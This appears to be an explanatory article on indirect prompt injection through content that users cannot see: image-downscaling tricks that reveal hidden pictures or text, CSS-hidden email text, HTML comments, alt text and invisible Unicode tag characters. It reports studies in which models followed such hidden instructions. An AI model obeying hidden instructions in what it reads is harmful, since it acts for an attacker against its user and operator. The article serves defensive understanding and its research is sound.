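# Hidden instructions in images and emails that language models read and users do not see

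## How images and emails reach a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do the assistants that summarise email in mail programs. Many of these models also accept pictures, and those that do are usually called vision-language models.

An assistant's user sees a photo or an email on a screen, while the model receives a version that other software has prepared from the original, often after shrinking the picture or removing the email's formatting. The two versions are usually similar enough that nobody notices a difference. An attacker can deliberately make them differ so that the model receives words the user never sees, and the model may then follow those words as instructions.

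The *displayed version* is the image or email as the user sees it on screen. *Preprocessing* is everything software does to the image or email before the model receives it, and the *model input* is the resulting text and image data.

### One input with several authors

When someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model's input comes from at least three sources. The operator, the company or developer that runs the assistant, wrote standing instructions. The user typed or clicked a request. The sender, who may be a stranger, wrote the email. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text or image that a model processes, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence.

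*Prompt injection* is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). At the time, developers built products on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by adding incoming text to a fixed instruction. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had published examples in which the fixed instruction asked for a translation into French, but the text to be translated contained a conflicting order. GPT-3 followed the order in the text, even when Goodside lengthened the fixed instruction to warn of this trick.

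Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their design at the time. David C came to much the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The article explains that a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and nothing in that calculation separates instructions from data.

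Developers label the parts of the input, for instance as "user" for the person's request and "tool" for content that software has fetched, but the labels are also just input. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking. They found that style matters more than the label, and that injected text occupies the same internal region as the trusted role it imitates. In one test, they planted forged reasoning, which models treated as their own. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, up from baselines near zero. It was more likely to work when a model confused the roles more strongly, which could be measured before the model produced any output. The 60% figure shows that the labels are not dependable, but it comes from a purpose-built imitation, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary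 sentence hidden in an email would work.

In *direct* prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the unwanted instructions, as when a user persuades a company's chatbot to ignore its rules. In *indirect* prompt injection, someone else places them in content the model is asked to read, such as an email, a web page or an image. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without access to the recruiter's software, hides text in a CV, knowing that the software will pass the CV to a model for scoring.

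Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on real products. At the time, the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open. The researchers found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. They also listed email as a route, since an attacker can simply send one, and expected images to become another as models began to accept them.

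### From photograph to patches

Phone cameras commonly produce photos 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high. The user's screen probably has fewer pixels, so the viewing program scales such a photo to fit. The user can still zoom in and inspect every pixel of the original.

The model's copy of a photo can first differ from the user's in the app that sends it, because some apps crop or shrink images before sending them. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of poor habits in software built on language models, describes many systems that send full-size images and leave any cropping or shrinking to the model's provider. It advises developers to do both in their own code instead. Shrinking may therefore happen in the app, at the provider, or at both in turn.

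The provider may then shrink the image. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes its full rule for this. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which counts as one token. An image of width *w* and height *h* uses ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. For Claude 4.7 and later models, neither side may exceed 2,576 pixels and the total may not exceed 4,784 tokens. Anthropic shrinks a larger image, keeping its proportions, to the largest size that meets both limits.

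At full size, the example photo would need 143 × 108 = 15,444 tokens. It is shrunk to 2212 by 1659 pixels, which needs 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens, so the model receives fewer than a third as many pixels as the original. The bottom row of patches is not quite full, and empty padding fills the gap, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide.

An image encoder, a part of the model, then turns the patches into lists of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a general scheme in which each kind of input *X*ᵢ has its own encoder, giving *Z*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ). The model fuses the results into one joint representation and generates its answer from that. Words in a picture and typed words pass through different encoders but end up in the same representation, which is why a model can take a sentence in a photo as a command.

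The size at which the same photo reaches a model varies a good deal between models and settings. Vohra and Xu calculated most of the sizes below in *Know When to Zoom* (2026). The sizes for GPT-6's "low" setting and for GPT-4o come from applying OpenAI's published rules to the photo.

| Model and setting | Documented limit | What a 4000 × 3000 photo becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 |
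| Earlier Claude models | 1,568 pixels a side and 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 |
| GPT-6, default | no shrinking up to 65,535 pixels a side; rejection above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 |
| GPT-6, "high" | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 |
| GPT-6, "low" | 512 × 512 pixels | 512 × 384 |
| GPT-4o, default | 2,048 pixels a side, then 768 on the shorter side | 1024 × 768 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 1,120 tokens | 1,064 tokens, perhaps 2,300 pixels wide |

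OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its current default is unusual because GPT-6 Astra keeps an ordinary photo at full size. If an image needs more than 30,000 patches, the service returns an error instead of passing the image to the model. OpenAI documents this for GPT-6 Astra, and Vohra and Xu found the same behaviour in GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. A trick that depends on the provider shrinking a phone photo therefore doesn't work at this default, although the app may still shrink the photo before sending it.

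Google's *Media resolution* guide lists maximums of 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, depending on the setting, but does not give the matching size in pixels. For Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, Google's *Vision understanding* guide explains that the token budget determines how much an image shrinks. The table's pixel figure for Gemini is an estimate. Vohra and Xu inferred it from the smallest printed code that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read, and they warn that it may be too high.

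Companies shrink images to save money and time. Google describes its setting as balancing answer quality against cost and delay. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so a thousand copies of the example photo cost about $19 after shrinking and would cost about $62 at full size.

In Vohra and Xu's tests, the token counts calculated from the documented rules matched the counts that the services reported for every test image they accepted. Shrinking an image also makes small text harder to read. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read capital letters 4.2 pixels tall half the time on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but the letters had to be 12 pixels tall on an image 8,000 pixels wide, which Claude shrinks heavily.

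Shrinking an image normally removes words from the model's input, such as small print that a user can still read by zooming in on the original. But it can also create a hidden instruction, with words that appear in the model's input and that the user does not notice in the original. This can happen through aliasing, a false pattern that appears when fine detail is sampled too sparsely.

Claude uses only the first frame of an animation, while the user may watch all of it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes an image file's metadata, such as the date and the camera used, to the model, so text placed there does not reach the model with the image.

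Most of the shrinking happens without notice. Anthropic's service resizes oversized images by default, though a developer can ask for an error message instead. But it rejects oversized screenshots from Claude's tools for operating a computer or a browser, and the developer's own software has to shrink them.

### From stored message to summary

A mail server stores an email as one long file. The file begins with headers, which give the sender, recipient, subject and date, along with a lot of routing information that few people look at. The body follows, which many senders supply in both plain text and HTML, the formatting language of web pages. The file also contains any attachments and embedded pictures, in encoded form.

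To display an email, the mail program picks one version of the body, normally the HTML one, and applies the formatting. It leaves out most of the headers and may also collapse earlier messages in the thread.

The assistant uses other software to prepare the same stored message for the model. This software also picks a version of the body, which may differ from the one shown to the user. It commonly strips the formatting and may cut a long thread to save tokens. It then places the text in the model input together with the operator's instructions and the user's request. The model writes a summary, which the user reads on screen.

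The displayed version and the model input can part at each of these choices:

- The two sides may use different versions of the body, and nothing in the mail format forces the versions to match.
- The mail program applies the formatting, which can affect whether a piece of text is visible at all, while the assistant's software may discard the formatting and keep the text.
- The assistant's software may include headers, folded text or attachments that the user never opens.

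A picture attached to an email is shrunk as described above. For PDF files, Google's token table lists "native text" alongside the page images at several settings. At those settings the model receives both the text stored in the file and a picture of the page. The two can differ, and David C's job applicant could benefit from such a difference.

Someone who reads only the summary never sees the displayed email, so even its plainly visible text is hidden from them.

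### Four steps to a working attack

For a hidden instruction to do harm, four things have to happen.

1. Concealment: the user does not see the instruction.
2. Delivery: the model receives it.
3. Compliance: the model follows it.
4. Consequence: harm results.

A hidden instruction can fail at several points. The assistant's software may discard the text that the mail program hides, so the instruction never reaches the model. A model that does receive the instruction may ignore it and continue with its summary, or mention the strange passage to the user. A model that follows the instruction may have little power to do damage.

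How much harm a hidden instruction can do depends on the product. An assistant that only writes summaries can still mislead, for example by misreporting what a message says. Greshake and colleagues noted that an assistant that can read private data and send mail could do more harm by passing the data to the attacker, or by forwarding the injected text to new victims like a computer worm. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which an attacker who controls the text has direct access to every tool the model can use.

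The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that its first step works multiplied by the chance that each later step works, given that the earlier ones have. The whole attack can therefore succeed much less often than any single step. For example, if an attack had four steps and each worked 80% of the time, the whole attack would work only about 40% of the time.

Few studies cover all four steps. A researcher who pastes an instruction straight into a model's input can test whether the model follows it, but not whether the instruction could be hidden from a user or reach the model through an image or email. A company that scans real mail can find hidden text without knowing whether any model ever received it. A demonstration on a working product can cover all four steps, but only for that product at that time. The sections below state which steps each kind of evidence covers.

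## Why shrinking an image can change what it shows

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as numbers for its brightness and colour. A greyscale pixel needs only one number, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. Software shrinks an image by computing a smaller grid from the larger one. It can do this in several ways, and for some images the method determines what the smaller version shows.

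### Sampling and aliasing

A program might need to halve the length of a row of eight pixels that alternate between black and white, starting with black. The simplest way is to sample the row, which means keeping some pixels and dropping the rest. If the program keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh pixels, the new row is solid black, but if it starts one pixel later, the row is solid white. If it averages each pair of neighbours instead, the row is solid grey.

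The stripes disappear in every case, but grey is still a fair match for the original, because fine black and white stripes look grey from a distance. The solid black row shows a dark area that the original did not contain, which is a simple example of aliasing.

Aliasing can also produce new patterns. Suppose the stripes repeat every nine pixels and the program keeps every eighth pixel. Each sample then lands one pixel earlier in the cycle than the last, so nine samples cover the whole cycle. The new row has a single broad stripe in place of the original's eight narrow ones. Striped shirts sometimes shimmer on television for a similar reason.

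*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect with the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, by which reconstructing a signal from samples requires a sampling rate at least twice the signal's highest frequency. An image therefore needs at least two samples for each full cycle of its finest pattern. The alternating row completes a cycle every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel gives only one sample per cycle. With so few samples, different originals can look the same, so the solid black row could have come from stripes or from a row that was black all along.

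*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) describes the standard remedy, which is to blur the image before sampling it. This blurring, called anti-aliasing, removes detail too fine for the small grid, so the detail cannot appear as a false pattern. The more an image shrinks, the wider the blur has to be.

### One new pixel from 64 old ones

Suppose a program shrinks a picture by a factor of eight in each direction, so that each new pixel stands for a block of 64 old ones. GPT-6's "low" setting shrinks the 4000-pixel phone photo by a similar amount, a factor of 7.8. The common resampling methods differ in how many of the 64 pixels they use.

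| Method | How it computes a new pixel | Old pixels used | Share of the original used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | copies the closest old pixel | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, without anti-aliasing | weighted average of a 2 × 2 group | 4 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic, without anti-aliasing | weighted combination of a 4 × 4 group | 16 | 25% |
| Area averaging | plain average of the whole block | 64 | 100% |

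Quiring and colleagues give a formula for these shares. Each method computes a new pixel from the old pixels inside a small window, called a kernel. If the window is σ pixels wide and the image shrinks β times in each direction, the share of old pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². The bilinear window is two pixels wide, so at a reduction of eight the share is (2/8)², or one sixteenth. At a reduction of sixteen it falls to one sixty-fourth. The window for area averaging is always as wide as the block, so the share stays at 100%.

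When a white block of 64 pixels with one black pixel in it is shrunk to a single pixel, nearest neighbour gives black if it copies the black pixel and white otherwise. With bilinear, the black pixel lowers the result from 255 (white) to 191 (light grey) if it is one of four equally weighted pixels, and otherwise has no effect. Area averaging gives 251 wherever the black pixel is, which hardly anyone could tell from white.

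The choice of software and resampling method rarely matters much for ordinary photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers (programs that name the main object in a picture) with six combinations of software and resampling method. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, varied only between 76.7% and 78.0%. Large differences occur only in images with unusual fine detail, which can be accidental or deliberate.

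### Why two programs disagree about "bilinear"

Developers usually shrink images with a library, a package of ready-made functions, such as OpenCV, Pillow, TensorFlow or PyTorch. Methods with the same name can produce very different results depending on the library.

Libraries shrink the same image differently mainly because their windows, the areas of the original image that they combine into each new pixel, differ in width. Parmar and colleagues shrank a drawing of a circle by a factor of eight with several libraries. Pillow widens its window in proportion to the reduction, and its small circles were smooth. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, at their default settings, kept the window at a fixed width, and their circles had severe aliasing, much as if the software had picked out single pixels.

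Quiring and colleagues read the source code and found that OpenCV's bilinear window is always 2 pixels wide, while the width of Pillow's is twice the reduction factor. When each side of an image shrinks by a factor of eight, OpenCV computes each new pixel from 4 old ones, and Pillow uses 256, in a 16-by-16 window. Pillow's windows overlap, so every old pixel counts towards several new ones. In Pillow, only the nearest neighbour method still reads a single old pixel for each new one.

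Rounding is another reason. When the ideal sampling point falls exactly between two pixels, the program has to round to one of them, and libraries round differently. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a test image of 6 by 6 pixels, a two-dimensional version of the alternating row above. When they shrank it to 3 by 3 with nearest neighbour, the result was entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV.

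Predicting what the model receives therefore requires knowing the library, its version, its settings and the exact image sizes before and after shrinking, as well as the resampling method, such as bilinear.

### Hiding one picture in another

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, were the first to show that someone could exploit the way software shrinks images. They made pictures that look like a sheep to a person but turn into a wolf when software shrinks them for an image classifier. The classifier then correctly labels the smaller image as a wolf.

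They found that the attack worked against the default scaling method in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three toolkits for building such classifiers. They did not verify it against area averaging, but warned against assuming that method is safe.

They also tested image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The companies did not disclose how they prepared images, but the researchers could infer it from the services' answers. They collected 935 pictures in 17 categories, none of which included sheep or anything similar, and hid the same picture of a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every picture. Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the report, and three were working on a fix when the paper appeared.

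Xiao and colleagues also describe when the trick fails. If the image shrinks only a little, too few pixels go unused, and the altered pixels become noticeable. A dark picture is hard to hide in a bright one because dark dots show up on white. Cropping or blurring the image before shrinking it can also spoil the effect, unless the attacker knows about this step and can allow for it.

The same pictures also affected web browsers, which shrink images to fit a page, so a person looking at a reduced image in a browser may see the wolf too. Because the displayed version depends on the user's screen, zoom level and software, a hidden picture can appear by chance.

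#### The cause

Quiring and colleagues traced the attack's success on so many libraries to the combination of two ordinary operations. The software computes each new pixel from a small window of old ones, and it moves the window by a fixed step equal to the reduction factor. When the step is longer than the window, the software skips the pixels in between. An attacker can therefore control the small image by changing only the few pixels the software uses, leaving the rest of the large image as it was.

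Shrinking the image reveals the hidden wolf before the classifier is involved. Researchers had long known of "adversarial examples", images with slight changes that exploit errors in a particular model. A perfect classifier would resist those, but it would still report the wolf, because the shrunken image it receives shows one.

If this explanation is right, the attack should be easy to conceal when the reduction is large and the window narrow, and hard to conceal otherwise. Quiring and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of pictures, at reduction factors between 2 and 10. They could produce the intended small picture in nearly every setting, judging by a classifier's output. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method.

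The difficulty for an attacker is hiding the alteration. In one study, 36 people looked at altered pictures and said what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the alterations went unnoticed when the pictures were shrunk by more than a factor of five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the participants spotted the hidden picture every time. These methods compute each pixel of the small picture from a wide window of pixels in the large one, so an attacker has to change so many pixels that the large picture changes too.

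Many current models don't shrink a phone photo by more than a factor of five. The 4000-pixel photo shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 in each direction for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 3.9 for GPT-4o. But whoever makes an image chooses its size, and a larger image shrinks more when a model has a fixed size limit.

#### Why area averaging resists

Area averaging uses every pixel, so an attacker has no skipped pixels to exploit. To make a white block black in the small picture, the attacker has to blacken all 64 of its original pixels, which makes the block black in the large picture too. Making it mid-grey requires blackening about half of them. A person viewing the picture from a normal distance also blends neighbouring pixels, so a change in a block's average tends to be visible.

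Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area averaging. Both produced the intended small picture every time, but they overwrote much of the large picture and left parts of the hidden one visible in every case. The attack that changed as few pixels as possible still altered about half of them in most images. Choosing the most favourable large picture for each hidden one didn't help enough.

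They recommend area averaging where its blur does not harm later steps, and they also designed filters that clean an image before a vulnerable method shrinks it. They tested only photographs, with one classifier. A few words on a plain background are easier to hide than a photograph of a dog, so the thresholds from the user study may not apply to text.

#### Which software was vulnerable

The cause lies in the settings, so a developer can often remove it by changing one of them. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured how much difference this makes. He hid 1,000 photographs in 1,000 others, shrank the results with TensorFlow, and classified them with Inception. The table gives the share of images for which Inception's first answer was right.

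| Images and setting | Named the visible picture | Named the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, default setting | 86.9% | none hidden |
| Altered images, default setting | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Unaltered images, anti-aliasing on | 85.0% | none hidden |
| Altered images, anti-aliasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% |

At the default setting, Inception recognised the hidden photographs about as well as it normally recognises unaltered ones. Anti-aliasing stopped the attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two percentage points, probably because of the blur, and could make shrinking a large image take orders of magnitude longer.

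The attack also depended on the exact size to which the image was shrunk. Lohn had designed the images for Inception, which takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. VGG16, a classifier that takes 224 by 224, almost never named the hidden photograph when given the same images. Its accuracy on the visible photograph still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because scattered pieces of the hidden one got into the small version. An app that shrinks an image before sending it to a provider could break up a hidden picture in the same way. But one file can hide different pictures for different sizes. Lohn made an image that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at Inception's size and a boat at VGG16's.

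In 2020, the popular libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, but scikit-image was not, because it applied anti-aliasing unless a developer turned it off. Lohn judged Pillow harder to attack, and PyTorch less exposed because its image package relied on Pillow. He thought Pillow resisted attacks because it shrank images in several steps, but Quiring and colleagues, who had inspected the code, attributed the resistance to the widening window.

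PyTorch's image package has since changed to apply anti-aliasing by default for the bilinear and bicubic methods, starting with version 0.17, according to the documentation for its *Resize* function. Earlier versions applied it by default to images in Pillow's format, but not to images that the developer had already converted into PyTorch's own format.

TensorFlow still offers anti-aliasing as an option. According to the documentation for *tf.image.resize*, the option widens the window when an image shrinks. It has no effect on nearest neighbour, which never blurs, or on area averaging, which always does. It was off by default in TensorFlow 2.0, and is also off by default in the newer *tf.keras.ops.image.resize*. Developers who don't know about the setting can therefore still build a system with the weakness that Xiao and colleagues found.

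### What the user sees and the model cannot

Shrinking can also remove something that the user sees, such as small print, from the model input. Some loss is unavoidable, because a block of 64 greyscale pixels can take 256⁶⁴ forms, while the one pixel that replaces it can take only 256. Whatever the method, a huge number of different blocks must give the same result. For example, two neighbouring pixels with values 100 and 140 average to 120, and so do two pixels that are both 120. The original shows an edge in the first case and a flat surface in the second, but the shrunken result is the same.

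In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this effect to test vision-language models. They built pairs of images that look different to a person and have different correct answers to the same question, but reach the model as bit-for-bit identical data. In one pair, the answer depends on the number of marks, which is three in one image and two in the other.

#### The theorem

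Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that no model can do better than chance on such a pair. The argument is short. Suppose the model has to judge whether a statement about the image is correct, and the statement is true of one image and false of the other. Since the model receives the same data for both, it accepts the statement with the same probability *p* in each case. It is right with probability *p* on one image and 1 − *p* on the other, and the average is

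½ (*p* + 1 − *p*) = ½.

This holds for any model, however capable, even if it reasons for longer, examines the image again or takes a vote among many attempts, because all of these start from the same data. Only new information about the original, such as an enlarged crop, can help.

The theorem assumes that once the two images become identical, no part of the system goes back to the original file or an earlier version of it. A system that also sends the model a sharper copy of each image would break this condition, unless the sharper copies are identical too. The question, the settings and any other input must also be the same for both images, and any randomness in the model's answers must not depend on the image. To check that the data were identical, the researchers compared digital fingerprints of everything the image software passed to the model.

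#### The audit of 20 configurations

The theorem doesn't show whether such pairs exist for the software that people use. Common shrinking code works with whole-number weights, so Cakiroglu and colleagues could calculate exactly which differences between two images vanish when the images are shrunk. They prove that every shrinking operation of this type erases some differences. But a difference is usable only if it changes no pixel by more than 255, the distance from black to white.

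Whether a pattern that vanishes when an image is shrunk can fit within the range of pixel values depends heavily on how much the image is shrunk. When bicubic resampling halves an image, the smallest such pattern changes no pixel by more than 3. When the image is reduced by a factor of 1.5, a pattern away from the image's edges would have to change some pixel by at least 28 billion.

They then examined 20 configurations, each consisting of the bicubic shrinking step of a released model's software with a stated size before and after.

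| Reduction in each direction | Configurations | Can the construction produce a pair? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 or 6 times | 17 | yes |
| 1.5 or 2.5 times | 3 | no |

The 17 positive results show that pairs exist at those sizes. The three negative results are weaker evidence because they rule out only the kind of pair that the researchers' method builds. Two different images could still match after shrinking for some other reason, such as rounding. Four of the 20 configurations, including two of the three negative ones, use sizes that the software would not normally use.

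Tests on real models matched the predictions. The researchers built 45 pairs of images for three vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and VisualPRM, and the two images in every pair reached the model as identical data. None of the 147 control attempts produced identical data. The researchers could compare the models' internal scores for 18 of the pairs, and those scores matched exactly.

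Such exact matches probably rarely happen by accident, but someone who wants to hide a detail from a model can choose the image's size to produce one. Cakiroglu and colleagues took 200 images from a standard test set, and the software would not have shrunk any of them by a whole number. After they resized the images so that it would, 48 could carry a pair, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of those. A model that receives an image at full size, as GPT-6 Astra does with an ordinary phone photo, is not exposed.

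#### Averaging protects against one problem only

Area averaging makes content hard to hide, but it does not prevent these pairs. It is the same operation as Pillow's "box" filter at the whole-number reductions that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, and pairs were possible with that filter at every reduction where they could reproduce its arithmetic.

An attacker who wants to add content to the small picture has to change the averages of its blocks, which people tend to notice. To keep content out of the small picture, the attacker has to leave those averages alone and change only the detail inside each block, which averaging discards. For example, a fine chessboard and a plain grey square look quite different on a screen but identical after averaging.

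A model cannot detect which details were lost when an image was shrunk, so a user who asks whether a picture contains a warning may be told no even though the warning is plainly visible on screen. Asking the model to look again would change nothing. Sending a sharper crop can help, but only if it covers the right part of the image. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried a higher-resolution crop of the centre on 80 pairs, and the model's judgement improved on 13, got worse on 7 and stayed the same on 60.

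### From hidden pictures to hidden instructions

We know from the mathematics of resampling that the displayed image and the model's input can differ, and that either can show something the other does not. Anyone who knows the resampling method and the image sizes can compute exactly what the model will receive. This calculation covers delivery, one of the four steps of an attack. It also gives a good idea of how hard concealment will be, although only tests with people can show what they notice.

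The classifiers in these studies only name an object, so a hidden wolf was enough for the attack to succeed. A hidden sentence must still be legible after the image is shrunk, and the vision-language model must then read it correctly and act on it as a command. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, got all of this to happen on working products, but only experiments can show how often it happens and with which models.

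## Why an email's stored text can differ from what is displayed

Most emails are written in HTML, which uses tags to mark paragraphs, links and pictures. Style rules, written in a companion language called CSS, set the size, colour and position of the text. The mail program follows both to display the email. If a rule makes a sentence invisible, the user doesn't see it, but it remains in the stored email. Hiding text this way requires none of the arithmetic used to hide one picture inside another.

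Once the assistant's software has removed the tags and style rules, the invisible sentence looks like any other. For *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (2026), Gibney sent an email with hidden text to a simple summarising assistant built for Microsoft's Outlook. The recipient could see 537 characters, while the model received 1,009.

### What extraction keeps and drops

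Developers could avoid extracting text by rendering the document as an image for a vision-language model to read. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that this costs about a hundred times as much as extraction, and the gap grows with the document's length.

Li studied Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which also store text together with rules for displaying it. A program that extracts the text may differ from the Office program that displays it in which parts of the file it reads, whether it applies the display rules, and how it orders the pieces.

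Li put unique marker words in many places in test files and ran ten widely used extraction programs on them. In 19 kinds of place, at least one program extracted text that a person would not see in the normal view. In 12 others, at least one program omitted text that a person would see, such as a footer. Six of the seven programs that read spreadsheets also returned 1,000,000 from a cell that stored that number but displayed it in thousands, as $1,000.

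### Families of undisplayed text

#### Text hidden by styling

Senders of malicious email mostly use three groups of style rules to hide text, according to *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 report by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The first group makes the text tiny or gives it the colour of the background. The second makes it transparent or stops the mail program from displaying it. The third shrinks or crops the box around the text until nothing shows. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, also lists text placed underneath a picture or beyond the edge of the page, and fonts that draw a blank for each stored letter.

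A mail program applies the email's formatting rules, so it doesn't display text that they hide. A simple extraction program deletes those rules and keeps all the words. To find out whether a sentence was visible, the extraction program would have to work out its colour, size and position, and what lies behind and in front of it, which is most of the work of displaying the email.

Mail programs do not reliably remove styling that hides text. Gibney found that Outlook's editor strips this styling from text pasted into a new message. But when a program sent the email, the styling remained, even after Outlook received and displayed the message.

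The most detailed counts come from web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at language models. About 70% were in places that browsers never display. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reopened those pages, styling hid 2,703 of these instructions, 236 were visible, and most of the rest were no longer there.

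Low contrast between the text and its background was the most common method, with 2,397 cases, and was often combined with others. The researchers counted any text with less contrast than accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, so a determined reader could probably make out some of it.

#### Comments

HTML can contain comments, which are notes for whoever edits the code. Browsers and mail programs do not display them. Software that extracts only the text of a page usually omits them too, but a model that receives the raw document also receives the comments.

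Stored text can also differ from displayed text in files written for AI agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines "skills", documents that describe an agent's tools and how to use them. A person may review a skill as a formatted page, which doesn't show comments, and then give the agent the raw file, which includes them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the same difference on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most agents there read the raw text of a discussion, while people read the formatted page.

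#### Descriptions for screen readers

Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud. Authors attach a written description to each picture so that the screen reader can read it out. A mail program normally doesn't display this description when it shows the picture, but it may do so when it blocks the picture.

It makes sense for an extraction program to keep a picture's description, since that may be the only text that represents the picture. But the description may not match the picture. In one of Li's test files, the description of a drawing contained a false statement that a supplier had been approved.

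#### Plain and formatted copies

*Media Types* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996), one of the documents that define the email format, explains how a mail program should choose between versions of a message's body. The sender puts the plainest version first and the richest last. The program should show the last version it can display, normally the HTML one, and should not automatically show more than one.

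An email can contain both a plain-text and an HTML version of its message, and the two need not match. The assistant's software may prefer the plain-text version because it needs no extraction. In a 2019 discussion on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG, one participant recalled an objection raised when the format was designed, that if the two versions differ in meaning, one is "deficient at best and actively misleading at worst". Another replied that two versions are sent because not every recipient can read both.

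#### Characters with no visible form

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, includes some characters that only affect the layout of their neighbours. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner keeps neighbouring letters from connecting, as Persian spelling sometimes requires.

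These characters are invisible on the screen, but they are part of the text, so software that extracts the text normally keeps them. Unlike styling, they can also remain when a user copies the visible text and pastes it into a chatbot.

### Unicode tag characters

Tag characters are invisible characters that can spell out whole sentences. Unicode added them in version 3.1, in March 2001, according to the software company Compart's character database. They were meant to label plain text with its language, so that a program could identify a passage as French, for instance.

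A language label needs letters, so Unicode copied the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks into a separate block. Each copy is named after its original. For example, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists a "tag Latin small letter g". Because the copies had no use except in labels, programs could easily recognise and ignore them.

These language labels proved complicated and unnecessary, and the Unicode Consortium deprecated the characters in version 5.1. It restored nearly all of them in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emoji. The flag of Scotland, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell the region's code. Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence* describes such flags as the characters' only current use.

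Unicode tag characters can be present in a text without appearing on screen because the Unicode standard specifies this behavior. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a January 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, quotes Unicode's rule for emoji, which says that software that does not support tags displays them as invisible, with no effect on the characters around them. The post followed a discovery by Riley Goodside, who pasted text containing an invisible instruction into ChatGPT, which followed the instruction and created an image.

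#### How a model can recover the letters

A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, works from the stored characters rather than what the screen displays. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* explains that the tokenizer splits each tag character into a tag part and the original letter.

This is a slight simplification. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, a tag character takes four bytes. The first two are the same for every tag character, and the other two depend on the letter in a regular way. If a tokenizer has no token for a rare character, it typically splits the character into bytes, which give the model enough information to work out the letter.

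A model that has the information may not use it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to reply with a different answer. Some instructions used tag characters, and others used a code made of zero-width characters.

When the models could not run code and had no hint that anything was hidden, none followed the instructions more than 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. With both code and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed the instructions written in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 almost never followed those, but it followed the ones written in zero-width code in about 70% of cases. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently, but did not test this.

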